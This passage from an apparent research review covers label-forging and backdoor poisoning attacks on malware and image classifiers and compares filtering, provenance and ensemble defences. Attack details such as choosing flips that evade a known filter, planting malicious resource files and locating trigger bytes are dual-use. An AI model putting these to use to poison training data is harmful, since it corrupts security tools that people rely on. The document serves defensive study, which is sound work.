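| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the outcome depends on the feature space rather than the detector. I would make a weaker claim, because although no detector worked well in the poisoned space, the choice of detector still mattered in the small DINOv2 space. There, the prototype audit scored about twice as high as the neighbour test on dogs labelled as cats.

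The finding also applies only to detectors that use the label. Activation clustering looks for a separate group within one class. For images labelled "cat", its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned network creates the separate group when it learns the backdoor, so the group never forms in a frozen encoder's features.

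Filtering images by the poisoned model's loss was less effective than using a better feature space. To find 90% of the flipped dogs, a loss filter would have deleted 29,393 clean images, compared with 2,082 for the prototype audit on DINOv2 features.

### What retraining showed

Attack success here means the share of test images with the trigger that the retrained model assigns to the attacker's class. The table gives averages over three training runs. The prototype audit used the small DINOv2 and deleted as many images as the neighbour test flagged. The neighbour test flagged an image when more than half of its neighbours had a different label.

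| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

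SPECTRE, which looks for unusual variation within each class, stopped the truck attack by deleting 20% of every class. The prototype audit did slightly better by deleting 6% of the data. The audit was less successful with the other three pairs of classes, where attack success remained between 24% and 25%. Some of that is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels also mistakes 6% of dogs with the trigger for cats.

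SPECTRE was limited mainly by having to search all ten classes. When Dey and Islam specified which class contained the false labels, it found 83% of the flipped dogs but also flagged 1,739 clean images, a result roughly competitive with the prototype audit. A defender against AndroVenom would know which class to search, because that attack can only forge malware labels.

To explain why some pairs were harder, Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without alerting the neighbour test because at least half of their neighbours already belonged to the new class. The count was 265 for dogs relabelled as cats, 82 for cats relabelled as dogs, 72 for cars relabelled as trucks and zero for trucks relabelled as deer. Yet attack success after the audit was about the same for the three pairs with non-zero counts. The count may therefore indicate whether an attack can evade the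 audit, but not how often it will succeed afterwards. Even the first conclusion rests on a single pair with a count of zero.

### Why a better score did not always mean a safer model

Dey and Islam also tested confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions, with the same DINOv2 features and the same number of deleted images as the prototype audit. On dogs labelled as cats, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 against 0.951), but attack success after retraining was 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the audit.

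An AUROC of 0.951 means that a flipped image ranks, on average, below about 2,400 of the 48,500 clean images. The same average can arise when most flips are at the very top and a few are far down, or when most flips are just below a large group of clean images. A filter that deletes the top 2,728 images would catch far more flips in the first case. AUPRC reflects this difference, and it was correctly higher for the prototype audit, at 0.727 against 0.353.

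AUPRC isn't a reliable guide to safety either. On trucks labelled as deer, the neighbour test and confident learning had similar AUPRCs (0.614 and 0.584), but attack success was 8.6% after filtering with the first and 51.3% after filtering with the second. AUPRC summarises many possible cut-offs, whereas a filter uses one, and some flips probably contribute more to the backdoor than others.

Dey and Islam's other examples are weaker. A variant of the neighbour test scored better than the original but left attack success about three points higher on both pairs. For comparison, the prototype audit's result on dogs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs.

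As with Bi-Iocane, the few false labels a filter misses can be enough for a working attack. The prototype audit needed 3,432 deletions to find 90% of the dog images with flipped labels, so more than 150 flips must have remained after 2,728 deletions. In Jha and colleagues' truck experiments, the attack succeeded 12% of the time with 150 well-chosen flips and 55% of the time with 300.

### An attacker who knows the filter

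Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's encoder, scoring rule and threshold. The attacker considered only label flips whose suspicion scores stayed below a set limit, and chose the ones most useful for the backdoor.

The prototype audit found only 1.4% of the dog-to-cat flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place only five flips against the neighbour test, compared with 579 against the prototype audit. Dey and Islam think this is because the neighbour score is a coarse count, which an attacker can't lower gradually.

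Switching to the detector that the attacker had not prepared for caught more flips but did not clearly reduce attack success. In a further test, each filter deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour test caught 45.0% of the flips chosen to evade the prototype audit, while the prototype audit caught 28.4%. Attack success was 22.2% with the neighbour test and 24.2% with the prototype audit, a difference too small for three training runs to establish. Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more poison stops helping. They do not identify the cause, but the remaining flips may have been enough to sustain the attack. The conclusion rests on one pair of classes, so it needs more testing.

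Avoiding detection reduced the attack's success far more than the deletions did. Filtering lowered the success rate by only four or five points, so the rate must have been below 30% even without filtering, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the defence. With trucks and deer, requiring just a tenth of an image's neighbours to have the false label cut attack success from 99.9% to 1.7%. A filter may therefore protect a model mainly by limiting which samples an attacker can use. This attacker did not redesign the labels to suit the restriction, so a stronger one could regain some of the lost success.

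All these results come from one image dataset and one type of classifier, which is common in this field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of them on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and had almost never tested them against attackers who knew the defence. CIFAR-10 also suits DINOv2 unusually well. A neighbour vote on DINOv2 features classifies 96.3% of its images correctly, but Dey and Islam warn that this might not carry over to medical scans or satellite pictures.

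### Why label-free Android features did worse

Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan also compute their features without labels, so a forged label can't change an app's position in any of these spaces. Yet the neighbour vote failed to stop the attack on TikTok, and on clean data it reduced some classifiers' detections by more than the bulk attack had. The vote therefore needs a feature space that is independent of the labels and also places apps of the same true class close together.

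*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) calls this condition k-nearest-neighbour label clusterability. It holds when a sample and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class, and it becomes harder to meet as k grows. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) uses the same condition to find false labels from features alone.

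Dey and Islam's results support this explanation. DINOv2's features were independent of the labels for every pair of classes, but the prototype audit's AUPRC fell from 0.98 for trucks and deer to 0.73 for dogs and cats, which look more alike.

They counted the images that an attacker could relabel unnoticed. When the only two classes are benign and malware, the benign apps that an attacker could relabel unnoticed are the same ones that the filter deletes from clean data. Their neighbours are mostly malware, so they pass the vote with a forged malware label and fail it with their correct label. The damage that Lan and colleagues measured on clean data suggests that there were many such apps.

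Features can contain useful information even when distance separates the classes poorly. Drebin's linear SVM detected most malware because training gave each string its own weight. A neighbour vote gives every string the same weight, so an advertising network's address counts as much as permission to send text messages.

This explanation is inferred from comparing two studies that differ in many other ways. Dey and Islam had ten classes and no clones, while Lan and colleagues had two classes, used other classifiers and did not report how well the vote ranked forged labels.

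Clones would still be one another's nearest neighbours in a better feature space, but a larger k might be safe to use. Suppose the space separates the classes so well that 5% of the other apps around a group of 100 clones are malware, and 95% of the other apps around a genuine malware family of 80 are. With k = 301, a clone would have about 109 neighbours labelled as malware and fail the vote, while a member of the genuine family would have about 290 and pass.

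A prototype audit doesn't depend on k, but it would probably need several averages per class because malware comes in many families.

### Malware encoders that could replace DINOv2

*One Space, Two Views* (Karbab, 2026) offers the most direct candidates. Karbab listed the Android functions that each app's code refers to and passed the list to Qwen3-Embedding, a language model that turns text into 1,024 numbers. One version used the model unchanged. Another, BRIDGE-MATCH, learned to match each app with a report of what it did when run, and used malware labels only to choose which saved version of the model to keep. A third, BRIDGE-DET, also learned from the labels.

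The table shows how well a linear classifier separated malware from benign apps using each version's description of the code. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

| Encoder | Malware labels in its training objective | AUC, random split | AUC, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, unchanged | No | 0.978 | 0.929 |
| BRIDGE-MATCH | No | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| BRIDGE-DET | Yes | 0.995 | 0.975 |

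These high values don't show that a neighbour vote would work, because a linear classifier can use a few helpful directions and ignore the rest. In the unchanged model's space, the silhouette score for the two classes was 0.02, which means they overlapped almost completely. That figure may exaggerate the overlap, because Karbab's maps combined descriptions of code with reports of behaviour, which formed two distant groups. But with only ten labelled apps per class, a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.72 on the unchanged model's code descriptions, compared with 0.995 for BRIDGE-DET.

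BRIDGE-DET separates the classes much better, with a silhouette score of 0.76. But training it on forged labels could distort its features as it did ResNet-32's, so it would need trusted labels. BRIDGE-MATCH avoids that problem, and Karbab found that it kept individual apps more distinct. It is unclear whether it also places apps of the same class together. Most of the apps date from 2011 to 2014, and 47.8% of the test apps in the random split had the same code description as a training app.

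Fu, Pei and Tanha (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset*, trained an encoder on newer apps without labels. They made two copies of each app's features, randomly removed some features from each, and trained a network to predict one copy's representation from the other's. A linear classifier using the encoder's representations reached an F1 score of 89% on apps from 2024. But Fu and colleagues note that many benign and malicious apps have similar permissions, functions and instructions. This overlap could cause a neighbour vote to fail.

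*DexBERT* (2022) is an older, general-purpose language model for sections of Android code. A defender would have to combine its descriptions of many sections into one for the whole app. None of these encoders has yet been tested with forged labels.

A direct test would repeat Dey and Islam's design on Android apps. Researchers would forge labels on a random tenth of the benign apps and, in a separate test, add between 5 and 100 clones of many target apps. They would run the same neighbour vote and prototype audit on Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan features, on the label-free encoders, and on two networks, one trained with the forged labels and one with the original labels. Before the attack, they would measure how often an app's neighbours share its label in each space. After filtering, they would count the forged and genuine samples that each filter deleted, retrain the same classifiers, and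 compare TPR and ASR at a fixed FPR.

If separation matters most, the spaces with the purest neighbourhoods should give the best detection and lose the fewest genuine apps. But if the vote already finds most forged labels in Drebin's space and the retrained classifiers still perform badly, the problem is the deletion of useful samples, and a better encoder would help only if it led to fewer of these deletions.

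## Checks on the file, its origin and the training procedure

A filter uses only features and labels, but a dataset builder usually also has the files and can often find out where they came from. Lan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, suggest several checks that use this evidence. Neither team tested these checks on its own forged samples, so most of what follows about their effect is inferred from how the two attacks work.

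### Reading the resource files

Lan and colleagues recommend adding resource files to the features, so that the classifier reads the part of the app where AndroVenom hides its planted file. This would help the classifier more than the filter. If the extractor recorded a checksum of every resource file, an altered app would differ from the original in one feature among hundreds of thousands, which is too little for most anomaly detectors. But the classifier could fit the malware label by giving the planted file a large weight, and leave the weights of the app's real features almost unchanged. The genuine app doesn't contain the planted file, so the classifier should still classify it as benign.

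This works best if the same planted file turns up repeatedly. Lan and colleagues used only ten files, but thousands of known malicious files met their criteria. An attacker could put a different one in each clone, and the features the clones share would again be the best predictor of the false label. As Yang and colleagues stress, Bi-Iocane doesn't depend on a blind spot, so reading more of the file would probably not stop it.

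### Searching for near-identical programs

Lan and colleagues also propose looking for samples that have almost the same features but conflicting labels. This check suits clones well because the genuine TikTok app, if it is in the collection, carries a benign label among near-copies labelled malware. The builder should then examine the whole group, because a neighbour vote would delete the genuine app and keep the clones.

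If the original is missing, there is no conflict to find. For this case, Yang and colleagues suggest grouping very similar programs and limiting how many from each group enter the training set, or how much weight they get. To find these groups, a builder could compare checksums, fuzzy hashes (checksums that change only a little when a file does), header data or file structure. Keeping at most two programs per group would reduce 100 clones to two, and neither team tested an attack with fewer than five. Bi-Iocane's variants should be easy to group, because each differs from its base file by one kind of small change, such as a new timestamp or an extra section.

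AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes how McAfee researchers investigated a sudden rise in samples of one ransomware family on VirusTotal. Somebody had flooded the site with variants of a single file, made by repeatedly rewriting its code with a tool called metame. The variants' code was between 74% and 98% similar, but their text strings and compile times were identical. Some didn't run, yet they were still classed as the same ransomware. A search that required 90% similar code would have missed some variants, while a search by strings would have found them all. Compile times are easy to fake, so it makes sense to check several features together.

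The main drawback of a limit is that it removes genuine malware, since many families also consist of near-copies. A limit of two per group could shrink a family of 80 samples to a handful, although that is better than losing the whole family. A limit also does nothing against a bulk attack that alters each app only once. Builders may not know how many near-copies they have. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) examined five popular Android datasets and found that none of the papers describing them gave information about redundant samples.

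### Comparing a submission with the developer's original

Altering an Android app breaks the developer's signature. Android's *APK signature scheme v2*, introduced in Android 7.0, covers the whole file and reveals any change to the protected parts. But an attacker can sign the altered app again. According to Android's documentation, developers can make their own certificates without approval from a central authority. A valid signature therefore shows only that the app has not changed since somebody signed it. To check whether the developer signed it, the builder has to compare the certificate with the one on the official release.

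A mismatch proves that someone repackaged the app, but the malware label may still be correct, because criminals also repackage popular apps with harmful code. The builder then compares the app's contents with the original's. An app altered by AndroVenom for a bulk attack should have the same manifest and code as the original, plus one new resource file of 22 to 4,505 bytes. Repackaged malware would normally have new code or new permissions. Clones with added API calls also have new code, so somebody would have to read it to tell whether it is harmful.

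This check needs a trusted copy of the original, so it works best for well-known apps, which are also likely targets for an attacker who wants to damage a reputation. Most malware has no original to compare against, so the check cannot be used on it.

Lan and colleagues also suggest that antivirus companies could keep allow-lists of legitimate apps, identified by their original signatures. The operator of a classifier could do the same. If TikTok's real certificate is on the list, a poisoned model's false alarm about the app has no effect, even if the builder never found any clones. An allow-list would not protect small developers who are not on it, and it would let through malware signed with a listed developer's stolen key.

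### Finding the part that triggers the verdict

An Android app is an archive, so a builder can scan its component files one by one. Results from Lan and colleagues suggest that this would expose AndroVenom, because they chose the planted files by how many engines flagged each one on its own. In one of their two single cases, the planted file was a 55-byte image that drew 32 detections alone, compared with 22 for the whole app. If one file accounts for every detection and the app never opens it, the malware label applies to the file, not the app. The builder has to check that the app never opens the file, since some genuine malware hides its harmful part among the resources.

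Scanning every component takes many more scans than scanning the app once. But many apps share libraries and images, so a builder can store each result by checksum and reuse it.

A Windows program is often a single file, but a builder can narrow down which bytes the verdict depends on by blanking out part of the file and scanning it again. Yang and colleagues used this kind of search to design their attack. Each scan halves the remaining range, so finding each critical position in a one-megabyte file takes about 20 scans, and they needed 19 on average. The search took about two seconds per sample with engines on their own machines. VirusTotal's query limits would make it impractical for a large collection.

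The result is harder to interpret than for Android. The verdict on most genuine malware also depends on a few bytes, so a small trigger is not suspicious in itself. Its location is more informative, because Yang and colleagues put their byte patterns, where possible, in unused gaps or in sections without code. But Wressnegger and colleagues found that real signatures often match such places too, so location can only support other evidence.

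### Running the program

A builder can also run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. A benign program with a forged label should do nothing harmful, whichever attack produced the label.

Running every sample takes a lot of resources, so Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks for samples on which few engines agree, whose detection counts are close to the threshold, or whose labels change abruptly. With a threshold of ten, this rule would probably select AndroVenom's samples, which averaged 13 detections. It would probably miss many of Bi-Iocane's own benign samples, which averaged about 26 detections. Their labels also would not change abruptly, because an altered program is a new file with no earlier verdict.

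A model trained on trusted data might make a better selection. Dolejš and colleagues describe a system in which an ensemble either accepts an incoming sample or sends it for manual analysis. Their filter raises enough false alarms that an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about 26 hours for every 1,000 clean files.

If a program does nothing suspicious in a sandbox, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless. Bai and colleagues collected sandbox reports for 3,893 Android malware samples, and only 5.4% of the reports showed the malware sending data over the network. They think this was probably because the sandbox had a poor connection. A program that fails to run is just as hard to judge. An attacker's variants don't need to work, because they only have to be training data, but genuine malware may also be written not to run in a sandbox. Some programs can't even be installed.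 Lan and colleagues could not install about 6% of the altered apps they tried on emulated phones, mostly because those apps were built for a different processor.

### Labels from expert reports

Bai and colleagues took the labels for AndroTruth only from reports by security companies and independent analysts, not from antivirus votes. Each report had to name the malware family, identify the samples by checksum and contain enough technical detail for the team to check the claim. The team started with 278 reports and 8,421 samples. It could not obtain 245 of the samples, and it dropped four because the reports contradicted each other. Kaspersky, for instance, called one sample Youzicheng while IBM called it Cookiethief, and their descriptions of its behaviour differed too much to reconcile.

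The remaining 8,172 samples come from 276 reports published between 2016 and 2025. To forge a label in AndroTruth, an attacker would have to get an altered file into an analyst's report, which is much harder than triggering a signature. It is still possible because analysts sometimes rely on antivirus tools themselves, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

AndroTruth can't replace VirusTotal as a source of training data. It contains no benign apps, and it probably over-represents high-profile campaigns. It is also slow, since only 29% of the samples appeared in a report within 90 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year.

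It would be more useful as a reference. A builder could mix these samples into a training set, run a filter and count how many of them it deletes. This would directly measure the loss of genuine malware, which neither test of filters on forged labels measured. Bai and colleagues did not test forged labels.

### Training many models that vote

Instead of looking for forged samples, a builder can limit how much damage each one does. Deep partition aggregation (DPA), one of the six defences that Yang and colleagues tried, does this by letting models trained on separate groups of samples vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, form the groups with a hash function, which turns each sample into a number that decides its group. An added sample can therefore change only one vote. With two classes, a changed vote takes one from the leading label and gives one to the other,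 so the lead shrinks by two. If b models vote benign and m vote malware, r added samples cannot change a benign verdict as long as

b − m > 2r

This guarantee doesn't depend on what the added samples look like, so an attacker gains nothing by adding clones that protect one another. It does require that each sample's group depend only on that sample. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to data whose items depend on one another, under the same condition. Forming the groups by clustering the whole dataset would break this condition, because an attacker's files could then move genuine apps from one group to another.

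Suppose a builder trains 250 models and TikTok is the target. Five clones can change at most five votes, so they cannot overturn a lead of more than 10. A hundred clones could overturn any lead of up to 200, if a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

| Clones | Largest lead they could overturn | Benign votes that guarantee a benign verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 131 of 250 |
| 10 | 20 | 136 of 250 |
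| 50 | 100 | 176 of 250 |
| 100 | 200 | 226 of 250 |

With 125 clones or more, even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. These are worst cases. If the hash function spread 100 clones at random, they would land in only about 83 of the 250 groups. But the training set that Lan and colleagues used would give each model only about 132 apps, and a single clone among so few could well change the model's vote on TikTok.

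Small groups also make the models less accurate, as Levine and Feizi measured on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many added or removed images the vote could tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

Models with so little data agreed less often, so using more of them weakened the guarantee here, although more models should allow a stronger one. With 1,000 models the vote was wrong on more than half of the images, so there was no figure to report. On handwritten digits, which are much easier, 1,200 models still reached 95.85%.

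### How many models malware data can support

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests, as a rule of thumb, dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples one model needs. A small experiment by Lan and colleagues gives a rough idea of that number for Android. Boosted trees trained on 800 clean apps detected 79.0% of malware at an FPR of 1%, compared with 96.5% when trained on the full training set. The 79.0% figure is imprecise because the test sets were small, and a vote would probably do better than one model.

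If 800 apps per model is acceptable, Lan and colleagues' 32,878 training apps can support 41 models. The 41 models could withstand five clones if at least 26 of them voted benign, but they could never withstand more than 20. Yang and colleagues had about 169,000 training files, enough for 211 models at the same ratio. The 211 models could withstand 100 forged samples if at least 206 of them agreed.

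The guarantee applies to the total number of forged samples in the training set, though, including those aimed at other programs. Yang and colleagues attacked 60 programs at once, with 100 samples each, which is far more than 211 models can guarantee protection against. A guarantee against the bulk attack, with 3,287 forged labels, would require at least 6,575 models, each trained on five apps.

A cleverer way of combining the votes may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, this method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that it uses the learner that needs the fewest samples. The best way to improve it would then be to find models that learn from less data, such as simple classifiers that use features from a pre-trained encoder.

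The second version of Levine and Feizi's method lets every model use the features of the whole dataset but only the labels of its own group. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of 250 models rose from 55.65% to 90.33%, and the vote tolerated 124 changed labels for at least half of the images. This version assumes that the attacker only changes labels, but a label spoofer adds files. It also sorts the samples and assigns them to groups in order, so one added file can move many others to different groups. A builder could avoid both problems by keeping the hash function and using an encoder trained on separate, trusted data.

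The standard guarantee also assumes that a single false label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. If ten models all vote benign, the standard calculation assumes that five changed labels could produce a tie. If changing any one model's vote takes 20 labels, a tie would take 100. On CIFAR-10, ten models analysed in this way withstood 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models did under the standard calculation. Fewer, larger groups might therefore be enough, which would suit malware data. But this result comes from images and does not cover added files.

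Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller groups, and training 16 of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. However, classifying images took about six to eight times as long, and classification time matters more to anyone who scans large amounts of software.

A variant called Temporal Aggregation trains each model on data from a different period, so a burst of uploads like the one McAfee found would affect only a few models. But models trained on old data may miss new malware families.

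Yang and colleagues ran the only test on forged antivirus labels, but it provides little evidence about any of this because it used only five models. A fair test would use dozens or hundreds of models, vary the number of clones, and report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well as the attack's success.

### Who can fix the labels

Lan and colleagues deliberately say little about remedies. They argue that defences applied during training don't address the root cause, because anyone can still submit altered files to be labelled. They think a fix needs the support of all antivirus vendors, and that the main obstacle is the lack of a tamper-proof labelling process.

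Cleaning one dataset doesn't protect the next one, since the forged files stay on VirusTotal with their verdicts. A dataset builder can't change how some seventy antivirus engines reach those verdicts, and can't wait until they all agree on a reform. But the builder can already check files and use a training method that better tolerates wrong labels.

Vendors could help, without changing how they detect malware, by reporting whether a signature matched the program's own code or a file embedded in it. Builders could then label the two cases differently. Vendors have little incentive to do this, because an alarm about a known malicious file is correct from their point of view. VirusTotal is better placed to notice when one account uploads hundreds of near-identical programs. It can also remove forged samples, as it did when Lan and colleagues asked it to delete theirs, but somebody has to identify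 them first.

Builders can record where each sample came from. Yang and colleagues recommend separating public uploads from internal collections and curated feeds. Excluding all public uploads would also exclude much new malware, so the record is more useful for deciding which samples to check first and how much weight to give the rest.
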